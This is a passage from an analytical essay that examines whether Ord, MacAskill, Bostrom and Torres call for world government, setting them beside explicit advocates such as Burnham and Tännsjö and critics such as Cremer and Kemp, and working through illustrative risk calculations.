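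Ord guesses that humanity could better achieve existential security with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future. He suggests that something like a constitution for humanity could set out these constraints and provide for their funding and enforcement.

Ord therefore accepts binding limits on states, doubts that a single central government would be safe, and leaves open who would enforce the limits. On the five-step scale, he recommends international constraints and gives a pro tanto reason against a world state. Martin (2023) campaigns for a democratic world federation in *Existential Risk to the Future of Humanity* and complains that Ord dismisses the idea and has hardly read the literature on it. He calls Ord's recommendations "a prescription for failure".

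Even a bare minimum of power may be large. If the danger comes from a superpower, a binding constraint needs an enforcer that can restrain a superpower, and Bostrom concluded that such an enforcer would in effect be a singleton. If the danger comes from anyone with a small laboratory, the minimum may include inspecting every laboratory on Earth. Ord's formula adjusts the power to the threat but sets no upper limit on it. He told Fitch that institutions determined never to fail might overreach and diminish humanity's potential without anyone noticing.

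A constitution could set the ceiling. Ord observes that national constitutions have bound people for hundreds of years and include procedures for their own amendment. But each has the courts, police and taxes of a single state behind it. A constitution for humanity would need equivalents or depend on the most powerful countries choosing to obey it.

### The long reflection

Once humanity is safe, Ord wants it to enter what he and MacAskill call the long reflection. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, cites the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which defines it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilization works out what is ultimately of value. It would come before any immense, irreversible decision, such as spreading to the stars. Ord has written of centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested a million years. They reason that if humanity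 might last for billions of years, ten thousand years of thought would be a short delay and could prevent a permanent mistake.

Ord thinks people should be sufficiently confident, though not necessarily certain, about the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each "bold and potentially irreversible action". One of his examples is the genetic improvement of human biology.

When Koehler asked whether the reflection might look more like tribal politics than philosophy, Ord replied that he was taking the "perspective of humanity", asking what people would do if they could coordinate and act as one group. In the book, he describes this as casting humanity as a coherent agent, which is almost word for word how Pablo's entry defines a singleton. Ord uses the idea to think about priorities, and a person can ask what a united humanity would do without wanting to unite it. Still, a plan that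 only a coordinated humanity could carry out is little help in deciding what two hundred rival states should do, and the same is true of Bostrom's wise singleton.

Hanson argues that the long reflection would require the world government that Ord wants to avoid. Most irreversible change comes from many small local choices rather than a few momentous decisions. These choices influence one another and, within decades, add up to changes that people could undo only with enormous difficulty. The world's cities came to depend on cars, for example, through millions of purchases and thousands of new roads, without anyone deciding that they should. To prevent all such change for centuries, somebody would have to supervise ordinary life everywhere. This would take far stronger coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson writes that it "really would deserve the name 'world government'".

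The objection succeeds against a period of reflection that forbids all practically irreversible change. Ord asks for something narrower, since he is concerned with actions that could lock in much of humanity's future. A ban on sending settlers to other stars, for example, would leave people free to build roads, change their religion or invent a new kind of music. Hanson allows that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible, so he and Ord are closer than Hanson's title suggests.

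Could a treaty enforce even the narrow version? Suppose that ten powers are able to launch an interstellar probe, all have promised not to, and each has a chance of one in a thousand per year of breaking its promise. The chance that nobody launches for fifty years is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The probability is about 37% for a century and about one in 22,000 for a thousand years. Ordinary treaties survive occasional violations, but this one would fail at the first launch that nobody could catch.

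If the other powers can stop 99% of attempted launches, the chance of a thousand years without a successful launch rises to about 90%. So a promise might be enough for a reflection of a few decades, while a reflection of many centuries would require the power to intercept launches. That power need not belong to a single agency, because several states could each watch for a rival's probe and shoot it down. But they would have to stay willing to act against one another for a thousand years and resist the temptation to launch together. Strong norms would help by making attempts rarer. If each power's yearly chance of trying fell to one in a million, a treaty without any interception would have a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years, but nobody has shown how to make a norm that strong.

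Hanson also fears that the reflection would never end. After centuries in a static world devoted to debating values, many people might come to see that world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it. A fixed expiry date would remove the veto, but only if the institutions in charge gave up their power when the date came.

Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first, and to postpone momentous decisions until it has reflected. But Felix Stocker points out in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or a single dominant country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Creating either would be exactly the kind of decision that is supposed to wait. Ord's preference for minimal and amendable rules partly addresses this problem, since a treaty organisation is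 easier to dissolve than an empire. However, rules that are easy to repeal are also less likely to keep risk low for ever.

Some of the disagreement is about values. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* argues that Hanson has no strong wish to make the distant future good by present standards, so he sees little benefit in pausing to steer it. This may explain why the idea strikes him as crazy, but it doesn't answer his point about enforcement, which someone who shared all of Ord's values could also make.

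### MacAskill on locked-in values

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill fears that a single set of values could come to dominate the world and last indefinitely. A government able to lock in its values in 1700 might have made slavery permanent. He doubts that a full long reflection will ever happen, but treats it as an ideal that societies can approximate by staying open to moral change.

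In the passages quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, MacAskill's remedy is more cultural and intellectual diversity and fairly free migration, because people's decisions to move give some evidence about which societies are better. He also wants no culture to become powerful enough to conquer the rest by economic or military means. He suggests that this might require international norms or laws "preventing any single country from becoming too populous", which he compares to antitrust law.

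These proposals go against a singleton, at least one controlled by a single culture, but a population limit would need an enforcer with power over the largest countries. MacAskill recognises the general difficulty, which he calls the lock-in paradox, that the world may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* shows how badly the example could work. The United States and its close allies may already be strong enough to trigger such a rule, and would then have to stop immigration at once. Migration would no longer show where people want to live. People might also rush to enter a country that was approaching its limit. If the country's population grew through births, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce the limit humanely.

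The essay adds that antitrust law allows a firm to be a monopoly but forbids certain unfair ways of becoming one. The equivalent rule would let countries grow through births and immigration but forbid conquest. That rule would suit MacAskill's purpose better, since an alliance of independent states can resist a conqueror without counting anyone's citizens. But it would not help if one country became so powerful through peaceful growth that no alliance could resist it.

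MacAskill's later work gives another reason to keep several powers in existence. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse consider whether groups that never agree about values could still reach a very good future by trading with one another. Suppose two powers each control half of all the resources within reach. One cares only about the 1% near Earth, while the other cares equally about every galaxy. If they split everything evenly, each gets half of what it wants. If the first trades its distant resources for the other's nearby ones, it gets all of what it wants and the other gets 99%. A dictator with the first power's values would have no reason to leave the other anything.

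The trade has to hold after both sides have taken possession. Once the second power controls the distant galaxies, it could try to seize the rest, or threaten to do something the first power finds horrible unless the first hands over more. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard such threats as a serious danger to these bargains. Several powers can therefore reach a good future without a common ruler, but they still need a way to enforce their agreements, whether a balance of force or an authority they all accept.

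The 2026 note from Forethought, where MacAskill works, favours temporary rules for the first AGI project because designing an ideal world government is very hard, and people will do it better with more thought and help from advanced AI. This resembles a shorter version of the long reflection, except that a coalition would already hold decisive power while everybody else was thinking.

The note also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding one-person rule. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold. But the number of people represented is a rough measure of diversity. A few hundred million citizens of rich democracies may share many assumptions that the rest of the world rejects,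 and some of those assumptions could be among the mistakes that reflection is supposed to find.

### What would make the risk fall?

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the belief, on which much of this work relies, that making extinction slightly less likely would do far more good than fighting poverty or disease because the future could be so vast. Riley Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* explains that people who hold this belief often also think the risk of extinction is very high. Thorstad argues that the second belief weakens the case for the first.

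Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six this century. If it stayed there, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be

(5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16

A vast future would then be unlikely whatever people did today. Thorstad starts from a simple model in which every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and the risk in each century is *r*. The expected value of the future is

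*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

With *r* at one in six, this comes to 5*v*. Eliminating all of this century's risk, while leaving later risk unchanged, would raise the value to 6*v*. With *r* at 1%, it would raise the value from 99*v* to 100*v*. In both cases the gain is one century's worth of value, which is a great deal by ordinary standards but isn't astronomical, and it doesn't grow when the risk is higher.

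A lasting fall in risk greatly changes the result. If the risk is one in six this century and one in a million in every century afterwards, eliminating this century's risk is worth about 167,000 centuries. The timing of the fall matters almost as much as its size. If the risk stays at one in six for ten centuries before it drops, the gain is about 32,000 centuries, and if it stays there for fifty, the gain is about 23. Ord's argument depends on the dangerous period being short, and he expects it to last only a handful of centuries.

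Thorstad asks what would end the time of perils. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, report his complaint that people who expect a permanent fall in risk have mostly appealed to vague mechanisms such as growing wisdom. Ord's remarks to Wiblin and colleagues partly fit that description. He thinks the moral arguments for protecting humanity are strong and still little known, and that moral attitudes can change within a generation. His example is environmentalism, which went from obscurity to having a government minister in nearly every English-speaking country within about ten years. Koehler answered that factory farming and climate change had both got worse while concern about them grew, and that the share of vegetarians had stayed oddly flat. Ord pointed to falling coal use in Britain but conceded that whether moral arguments would win was a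 further question.

Wiblin suggested that people need not be confident that risk will fall. In a version that Ord worked through, the risk per century might be 50%, 2% or one in a million, so humanity would last about 2, 50 or a million centuries on average. If the three cases are equally likely, the last accounts for more than 99.99% of the expected length of the future. It still accounts for most of that length if its probability is only one in a thousand. This makes the astronomical case harder to defeat than the constant-risk model suggests, but it gives no reason why the probability should be as high as one in a thousand, which was Thorstad's question.

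A world authority is one possible mechanism, but it would have to arrive soon, last for a very long time and add little danger of its own. Suppose it cut every other risk to one in a million per century but had a 1% chance per century of becoming a permanent tyranny. A good future would then last only about 100 centuries on average, and eliminating this century's risk would be worth about 17 centuries, instead of 167,000 without the risk of tyranny. Treaties and norms must meet the same conditions. They avoid some of the danger of central tyranny, but have to keep working among rivals. Jebari and Adler answer Thorstad with a "world system of governance", which could be either a centralized world state or a voluntary union of sovereign countries.

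## Authors who openly predict or demand a world state

Jebari and Adler predict that a world system of governance will emerge, but they do not ask anyone to build it. They rely partly on the political scientist Alexander Wendt, who made a bolder forecast two decades earlier. A few other writers since 1945 have demanded a world state and explained how to get one. They are unusual, since "practically no one" in the academic debates that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys endorses setting up a coercive, centralized world government. Their texts are useful here because the demand is explicit.

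### Wendt's forecast

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence in a society. A world state would require countries to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept binding decisions about the use of their common force. They could keep their own armies, economies and local politics, and the world state would not need a single leader. Wendt thinks a completed European Union would be a world state if it covered the globe.

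In his theory, two processes lead to a world state. People and states want recognition, meaning that others accept them as having rights and standing of their own, and they will sometimes risk their security to get it. Jebari and Adler explain that unequal recognition does not last in this account because those who are denied it keep struggling, and the dominant side gets little satisfaction from the respect of people it looks down on. Meanwhile, the lack of any authority above states drives them to build more destructive weapons, so each conflict does more damage. States first accept one another's right to exist, which limits what they fight for, and later join forces against aggressors. But a great power can still leave and attack, so the system stays unstable until no state can leave.

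Wendt uses "inevitable" to mean that many routes lead to the same end, despite setbacks. He compares this to a puppy, which does not try to become a dog but will become one unless disease or death intervenes. He acknowledges the comparison's obvious weakness, which is that biologists have watched many puppies grow up, but there is only one world system and it has not finished developing.

He therefore looks for evidence in history, and cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has about 200 today. The number has halved about once every 260 years, and at that pace it would take roughly another 2,000 years to go from 200 to one. The trend therefore gives little support to Wendt's guess that a world state will emerge in 100 to 200 years, though he says that nothing in his argument depends on that guess. He could reply that modern weapons have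 sped up the process, but then his forecast would depend on the weapons and hardly at all on the trend. The number of states also rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent.

Vaughn Shannon objected in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) that the theory both neglects human choice and depends on it. He thought calling a world state inevitable distracted from the more useful question of what conditions would make one possible.

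Wendt calls his theory progressivist "in an explanatory rather than normative sense", which makes it a forecast on the five-step scale. He has sometimes gone further in public. Selke, reporting on a campus talk for a student newspaper, quotes him as saying that the United States "must go with the flow of history" to get the best deal it can in the new order. Here he is advising the country to adapt to a world state he expects anyway, although a superpower that followed this advice would help bring it about.

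### A world system of governance

Jebari and Adler use their term for any set of global institutions that would greatly reduce war between states, settle disputes with an authority that states regard as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. They argue that such a system would lower the risk of extinction in three ways:

- It would make war between great powers less likely. They think only a war on that scale could use enough nuclear weapons to threaten human survival, and that even an exchange between India and Pakistan probably would not.
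- It would reduce the rivalry that leads states to build dangerous things carelessly in peacetime. The Soviet Union could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and in 1979 one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax.
- It would help states to act together. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hoarded tests and protective equipment, and some spread false stories about foreign vaccines. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that without trusted global institutions, even a system for deflecting asteroids would add to the danger.

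The definition of the system already includes less war and easier cooperation, so the argument depends mainly on whether such a system will emerge. Jebari and Adler draw on three schools of international relations to address this question. Some realists, who think states care above all about security, expect nuclear weapons to make submission to a common power attractive, because even a small state can now destroy a large one. Jebari and Adler take Wendt's argument about recognition from constructivism, which emphasises ideas and identities. Liberals expect trade to make war too expensive, democracies to keep the peace with one another, and international institutions to last because they are harder to create than to maintain.

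These schools agree less than they seem to. Wendt himself notes that most realists expect rivalry between states to continue indefinitely, and that liberal forecasts hold only if trade and democracy keep spreading. Jebari and Adler support their guess of a few centuries partly with the growth of trade, from about 25% of world GDP in 1972 to 63% in 2022. But Britain and Germany were trading heavily with each other when they went to war in 1914.

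Thorstad considered whether uniting the world would make it safe. As Jebari and Adler report his argument, a government cares about its own citizens, and Americans are 4.2% of humanity, so a world state would have only about 20 times as much reason as the United States to prevent extinction. If the risk fell in the same proportion, Ord's estimate of a one in six risk per century would become one in 120, and humanity would last about 120 centuries on average. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit would come from removing the threat of attack. A government that expects no attack has no need to rush a new weapon into service, even if it cares no more about humanity than before.

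This is a good answer to the point about incentives, but it leaves open how far the risk would fall. They concede that their argument may not support a future of a billion years, and claim only that the following centuries "and perhaps millenia" would probably be survivable. They also count only extinction, so their calculation leaves out the main danger Ord sees in a world state, a permanent world dictatorship whose subjects would still be alive. They regard a voluntary union and a centralized world state as quite similar for their purposes, so their paper does not help in choosing between the two.

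The realist John Mearsheimer raises two other objections. He argues that institutions serve the powerful states behind them, so other states will not peacefully submit to them. He also thinks that no state can conquer the world, because oceans make it too hard to project power onto distant continents. Jebari and Adler leave the first objection to the liberals, who dispute it. They reply to the second that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberweapons give a future hegemon far more reach than the British Empire had.

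They have answered the objection that matters less to them. If oceans no longer protect anyone, conquest becomes easier, but their system needs an authority that states accept as legitimate, and Mearsheimer's first objection threatens this. A state that can strike a distant country may also still be unable to govern it, especially if that country has nuclear weapons.

### Burnham and the nuclear one-worlders

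The political scientist Daniel Deudney uses "nuclear one-worldism" for the view that nuclear weapons have made a world of fully independent states too dangerous. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, writes that in the first years after 1945 almost everyone who held this view wanted a world state. A committee in Chicago drafted a constitution for a full liberal democratic federation. Others wanted a minimal state whose only job was to hold all the nuclear weapons. Hans Morgenthau thought a world state was necessary but impossible until people gave the world the loyalty they now give nations. All of them feared that a world state would become a tyranny, and Deudney thinks none found checks strong enough to rely on.

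The American political writer James Burnham made the harshest proposal. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), he starts from the same fear as Bostrom, that one power could safely strike first, and compares a world with two atomic powers to "a grenade with the pin already pulled". He argues that abolishing the weapons would not help, because modern science could produce them again, and concludes that a single power must hold all of them.

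Burnham considers a voluntary world government the best candidate for this monopoly, but impossible in the few years available. Separate states have almost never united by free decision. The Greek city-states shared a language and culture and knew that Macedonia could defeat them one at a time, yet failed to unite. The thirteen American colonies had a common language and had just fought a war together, but uniting them still took what he calls a minority coup, and later a civil war. That leaves a world empire, which he defines as a state created at least partly by coercion, in which one group of peoples has more than its equal share of power. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could lead one, so he wants the United States to do it. The empire's one essential task would be to preserve the atomic monopoly, and it could otherwise leave its members a good deal of freedom.

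Deudney summarises this as a proposal to destroy the Soviet Union quickly and then form a world government. Burnham's chapters on American policy are a little less definite. He expects that creating an empire will quite probably involve war, but writes that the United States might need little or no force if others knew it was ready to use it. Contemporaries had no doubt that this was advocacy. Howe (1947) wrote that Burnham "bluntly calls for" a world empire dominated by the United States, and mocked his willingness to include Franco's Spain. In *Marxism and the Atom* (1948), a reviewer for The Spectator was suspicious of his claim that there were only two alternatives.

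The reviewer's suspicion was justified. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the war that Burnham thought almost unavoidable has not happened. If divided control had carried a 5% chance of nuclear war each year, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since then would have been about 2%. With a yearly chance of 1%, it would have been 46%. The absence of war is therefore strong evidence against a risk as high as Burnham believed, but little evidence against a lower one. Deudney also points to research suggesting that luck played a large part in the Cuban missile crisis.

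### Tännsjö's route through despotism

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö wants a world government that answers to an elected world parliament. He used to think that states could create one gradually, by adding a parliamentary assembly to the United Nations while countries with safe borders handed over military forces to it. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, Tännsjö (2019) calls that plan "overly naïve". He thinks only a world government can stop global warming, because each state leaves it to the others to cut emissions. The peaceful route runs into the same problem, because no state wants to give up its army until it is sure that the others are doing so. The gradual plan might work over many centuries, but global warming has to be stopped sooner than that.

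He therefore reverses the order. His steps are as follows:

1. A sudden and unmistakable disaster, such as the collapse of glaciers in West Antarctica, convinces people that the threat is real. (He fears that slower warming would only lead rich countries to close their borders.)
2. A worldwide popular movement demands action. It need not include a majority. In surveys after the Arab Spring, only 8% of Egyptians and 16% of Tunisians said they had joined the protests.
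3. The members of the UN Security Council conspire to take power, ideally with the tacit support of their governments, and nobody uses a veto to stop them.
4. This "proto-world government" deals only with global warming. It resettles refugees, divides the costs and threatens states that refuse with sanctions or force. No state may secede.
5. Because a despotism is unstable, the new rulers look for legitimacy and offer an elected parliament.

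The description of Tännsjö's 2023 book, *From Despotism to Democracy*, includes the slogan "First despotism, then democracy!" and extends the argument to the threat of war. He added in the abstract for a later seminar that the despotic government need not threaten national democracies, although it would take away their sovereignty.

The third step is the least believable. Tännsjö writes that once the coup succeeds, the old states no longer exist, so they cannot try to escape. But the next morning, each country's soldiers, police and tax offices would still take orders from the same people as before. A government could dismiss a disobedient ambassador within hours. Tännsjö concedes that the Council would at first have no forces of its own and would have to borrow them from powerful members. Members that agreed to lend forces would be the real rulers, and each would still prefer the others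 to pay.

Democracy might also never arrive. Tännsjö relies on the political theorist Robert Goodin's argument that rulers tend to become accountable to more and more people and that this seldom reverses. Goodin's examples come from states that had neighbours and rivals, where discontented citizens could find help or refuge abroad. Tännsjö also notes that the UN Charter allows a conference to revise it, but every permanent member of the Security Council would have to ratify the result. Any one of the despots' home countries could therefore block the final step.

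Immanuel Kant objected to world government because he thought that laws lose their force as a government's range grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would end in anarchy. Tännsjö replies that a world government should handle only problems that nobody can solve at a lower level. This answers Kant's worry about distant and ineffective laws but not his worry about despotism, which Tännsjö accepts for the sake of survival. As a total utilitarian, he wants as much happiness as possible over the whole of history, and he thinks that saving humanity would justify great hardship for people alive today.

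### Deudney's union without a central state

Deudney accepts that nuclear weapons require a new world order but rejects a world state. In his view, states could once survive wars with each other, but nuclear weapons have made them too fragile for that. Burnham's solution was a larger state, while Deudney wants an arrangement that protects separate states from one another.

He proposes a union in which nobody, including the union itself, may have nuclear weapons ready for use. Its members would declare all their plutonium and enriched uranium and stop producing more for weapons. They would dismantle their bombs but keep the ability to rebuild them, at similar, heavily protected sites that other members could monitor. They would ban or share weapons tests and open their laboratories. Several separate authorities would have to agree to any use of a nuclear weapon, and leaders who broke the rules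 would face trial as individuals. Unlike Tännsjö's government, the union would let members leave. It would not be a singleton, since it could not secure its own supremacy.

Requiring several approvals guards against a single reckless leader. If each of two authorities would wrongly approve a launch in one crisis in 100, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would do so in only one in 10,000. But the same false alarm might mislead both, so the real gain would be smaller.

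In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, the historian Campbell Craig argues that the union would fail because undemocratic nuclear powers would see it as American domination by other means. He draws on the failed negotiations over the Baruch plan in 1946. Stalin would not admit inspectors from an agency run largely by Westerners, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating was not good enough. Craig concludes that states will disarm only under a world government that controls all the weapons.

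The same history counts against Craig's solution, since neither side was willing to hand its security to a world government either. Craig grants that states would reject a world government dominated by a single country. Deudney's plan to keep the ability to rebuild also makes cheating less decisive than it was in 1946. If every member needs 90 days to rebuild a bomb and monitors discover a cheat after 30, the others could have bombs 30 days after the cheat does, provided their sites survive that month.

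The design suits nuclear weapons better than most of the dangers that worry Bostrom and Ord. All the material for nuclear weapons would fit into a school gymnasium, and it gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. A dangerous virus or computer program, by contrast, is easy to copy and hard to find.

### How the demands compare with Bostrom and Ord

An author who makes a full demand for a world state names an institution, describes how to create it and says that somebody ought to create it. The table compares the authors on these three points.

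| Author | Institution | Transition | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendt | World state with a monopoly on legitimate force | Five stages, driven by struggles for recognition and deadlier weapons | Forecast |
| Jebari and Adler | Anything from a voluntary union to a world state | Left open | Forecast |
| Burnham | American-led world empire | Atomic monopoly, political pressure and probably war | Recommendation |
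| Tännsjö | World government, later with an elected parliament | Coup by members of the Security Council | Recommendation |
| Deudney | Union of states with no central force | Successive steps of arms control | Recommendation, against a world state |
| Bostrom, 2019 | Authority able to overrule any state on major threats | Left open between one dominant state and many cooperating | Pro tanto reason |
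| Ord | Minimal binding constraints, perhaps in a constitution | Left open | Recommendation of constraints, with a pro tanto reason against a world state |

Burnham wants the United States to seek world leadership "openly and boldly". Nothing quoted from Bostrom or Ord resembles that demand. The parts of such a demand all appear in Bostrom's work, but not together. *Superintelligence* describes how a nation with a large enough lead could create a singleton, but doesn't urge any nation to do it. His 2002 paper says states should be ready to attack a single dangerous country, but the other states remain independent. Ord comes closer to naming something that people ought to build, but he names a set of limits on states.

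Tännsjö advocates a world state, even though he admits that his plan may fail and that a world state is at most something to hope for. He doubts whether the plan will work, whereas Bostrom declines to judge whether stronger global governance would be desirable on balance.

Burnham also warned that nobody would campaign for an empire under that name, and that its supporters would call it a "World Federation" or even the "United Nations". A suspicious reader could say the same of "global governance", but Bostrom says openly that dominance by a single state could satisfy his argument, and someone hiding an empire behind a softer phrase would leave that out.

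## Academic critics: Torres, Cremer and Kemp

Some academic critics consider Bostrom and the writers who followed him dangerous, even though these writers, unlike Burnham and Tännsjö, have not called for a world state. One of the most vocal critics is the philosopher Émile Torres, who once defended many of the ideas they now attack. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp study catastrophic risk and want to change how their field works. All three criticise longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, often the most important one.

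Critics of this kind can make three different charges, and each needs its own evidence:

- Bostrom and others recommend world government. A critic has to find a passage in which an author says that people should create one, all things considered.
- Their premises imply that people should create one, whether or not they say so. A critic has to identify premises that the authors accept and show that the conclusion follows from them.
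- Their work makes it easier for somebody else to justify one. This is a claim about cause and effect, so a critic needs evidence of what readers did, ideally officials who would otherwise have acted differently.

### Torres on ends and means

In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for the magazine Current Affairs, Torres quotes some of Bostrom's more detached remarks. Bostrom wrote that even the worst catastrophes in history, including the world wars and the Black Death, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He described a collapse of civilization from which humanity could recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

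Torres traces this detachment to arithmetic. In one example, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that 10¹⁴ people are still to come if humanity survives. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves an expected

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶

lives. On this view the policy is worth as much as saving a million people who are alive now, and Torres pictures Greaves and MacAskill flipping a coin to choose between the two.

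Torres asks whether any means would be off limits if the end is worth so much. Torres grants that some longtermists accept constraints, but writes that Bostrom has argued for keeping preemptive violence and global surveillance as options. In a report in the Taipei Times (2023), Torres calls it dangerous to combine a utopian vision of almost infinite value with a morality in which "the ends can justify the means". As an example of how far such reasoning can go, the same report cites the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people could die to stop a superintelligence that might destroy humanity. He answered that there only needed to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", and later deleted the message.

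"Options" is a fair word, since Bostrom recommended readiness for preemptive attack in 2002 and gave only a pro tanto reason for surveillance in 2019. But Torres does not accuse him in the essay of wanting a world government, and the evidence there would not support the accusation, because one sovereign state can preemptively attack another and separate governments can each watch their own citizens.

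The arithmetic does not lead to world government either, because a permanent tyranny could be as great a loss as extinction. The huge number of future people multiplies both the risk such a government would remove and the risk it would add, so that number doesn't show which risk is larger.

Torres has a stronger case about the harm to people alive today. If a world government lowered the total risk by only a millionth of a percentage point, and setting it up killed 900,000 people, the calculation would still favour it. Anyone who relies on the calculation without moral limits has to accept that result. Strong longtermism without such limits therefore removes most of the ordinary objections to a world government, though it gives no reason to think that one would make humanity safer.

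Defenders of Bostrom object that Torres quotes his sentences incompletely. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that priorities one to four should be to reduce existential risk, but Bostrom was describing what follows "for standard utilitarians". Torres answered that the target was the view Bostrom had set out, whatever Bostrom personally believed. That is a good defense of criticism of what the view implies, but it doesn't justify using the shortened quotation to report what Bostrom recommends.

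### Torres's supersingleton

Three years before the essay, Torres published a book chapter, *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (Torres, 2019), which first came out in 2018. It argued for something much closer to a machine ruler than anything in Bostrom's 2019 paper, which cites it.

Torres started from the premise that technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses were giving individuals and small groups unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars had proposed that states become a little "less liberal" and adopt mass surveillance. Torres thought this would not work, because the same spread of power was weakening states' ability to enforce the law. As a hypothetical example, if a government ordered everyone to carry a tracking device, a group able to release a plague might threaten the government until it withdrew the order.

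Torres concluded that the "only plausible escape" was to create a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a new social contract. A social contract is an agreement, usually hypothetical, in which people accept an authority in return for protection. A state that can no longer protect anyone has broken this agreement, but a sufficiently powerful machine might be able to provide the protection.

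So the chapter did favour rule by a machine singleton. Unlike Bostrom, Torres stated the danger as a fact, rejected the main alternative and named the institution that would solve the problem. On the five-step scale, this is at least a conditional claim whose premises Torres also asserts, which is very close to a recommendation. But Torres wrote that the supersingleton was the only plausible escape "at least from our present vantage point", which leaves room for a better idea, and the work Torres wanted people to prioritise was research on the control problem, or how to ensure that a superintelligence benefits humanity.

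The argument also has a gap. If states are already losing control of small groups, somebody has to prevent a catastrophe until the friendly machine is ready and stop those groups from building an unfriendly one first. Anything that could do both would itself be an alternative worth considering.

By 2021 Torres had reversed the conclusion. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres ridicules the hope that a friendly superintelligence would make other risks manageable as a nearly literal "deus ex machina", and writes that "Superintelligent machines aren't going to save us". In *Against longtermism*, published in the magazine Aeon the same year, Torres explains the change as "a former longtermist" who had published a whole book defending the general idea. Torres had come to see longtermism as possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world, because people who put humanity's supposed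 potential above everything else might be more willing to let actual people suffer.

That explains why Torres gave up longtermism, but the case for the supersingleton did not depend on that view. Someone who cared only about people alive today could accept every step of that case, since a plague next year would kill them too. To answer the 2018 argument, Torres would have to show that small groups are less dangerous than is assumed in the chapter, that states can cope with them, or that nobody can build a friendly superintelligence.

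The change of mind doesn't make the later criticism wrong. If anything, the chapter is a little evidence for it, because at least one careful reader of the literature on existential risk went on to argue in print for a machine with supreme power.

### Who defines the danger

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise what they call the "Techno-Utopian Approach" to existential risk. They describe it as a combination of three beliefs:

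- Transhumanism, which sees value in exploring forms of life beyond the present human one, such as enhanced bodies or digital minds.
- Total utilitarianism, which Tännsjö also holds and which counts an extra happy person as a gain.
- Strong longtermism, which tells people in at least some situations to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the distant future.

They present this as an ideal type, and acknowledge that individual authors hold the three beliefs to different degrees.

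Together, these beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom classified a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By maturity he meant roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition would put a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years, without major technological progress, in the same category as one that died out in a nuclear war. They doubt that most people would agree with that classification.

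The definition also limits the remedies. If people keep inventing, they may draw one of Bostrom's black balls and need worldwide surveillance to survive it, but stopping is an existential catastrophe by definition. Cremer and Kemp call this a trap of the approach's own making. Someone who doesn't regard an end to technological progress as a catastrophe can consider banning the most dangerous inventions, and has less need of an authority that watches everybody.

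They add that the people who define the danger and the remedy are few and unusual. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of the money comes from millionaires and billionaires. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are a smaller group within them. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

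These figures show that few people hold the whole set of beliefs. They don't show what the public thinks about global institutions, since neither survey was about that. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative group can still be right, but they argue that relying on one small group's values would be risky when nobody knows which moral theory is correct.

Cremer and Kemp extend this objection to Ord, who wants humanity to make itself safe first and decide on its values later. They argue that people cannot tell whether they are safe until they know which futures would count as a disaster, so they have to make some of the moral choices at the start. Ord writes that if "we" steer humanity to safety there will be time to think, and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" is. This matters for world rule because people would also set up the binding institutions during Ord's first phase, and whoever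 designed them would have to decide which kinds of society to prevent as dystopias.

Belfield (2021) gives a partial answer in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*. He agrees with many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but thinks that Ord's version of longtermism avoids them. Under Ord's definition, humanity could decide after long reflection never to leave Earth or change its biology without necessarily losing its potential, so the definition doesn't assume that everyone must want a technological utopia. It doesn't settle the choices that people would have to make before the reflection, although avoiding extinction is an easy one, and Cremer and Kemp agree that almost everyone would want to do so.

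### Emergency powers

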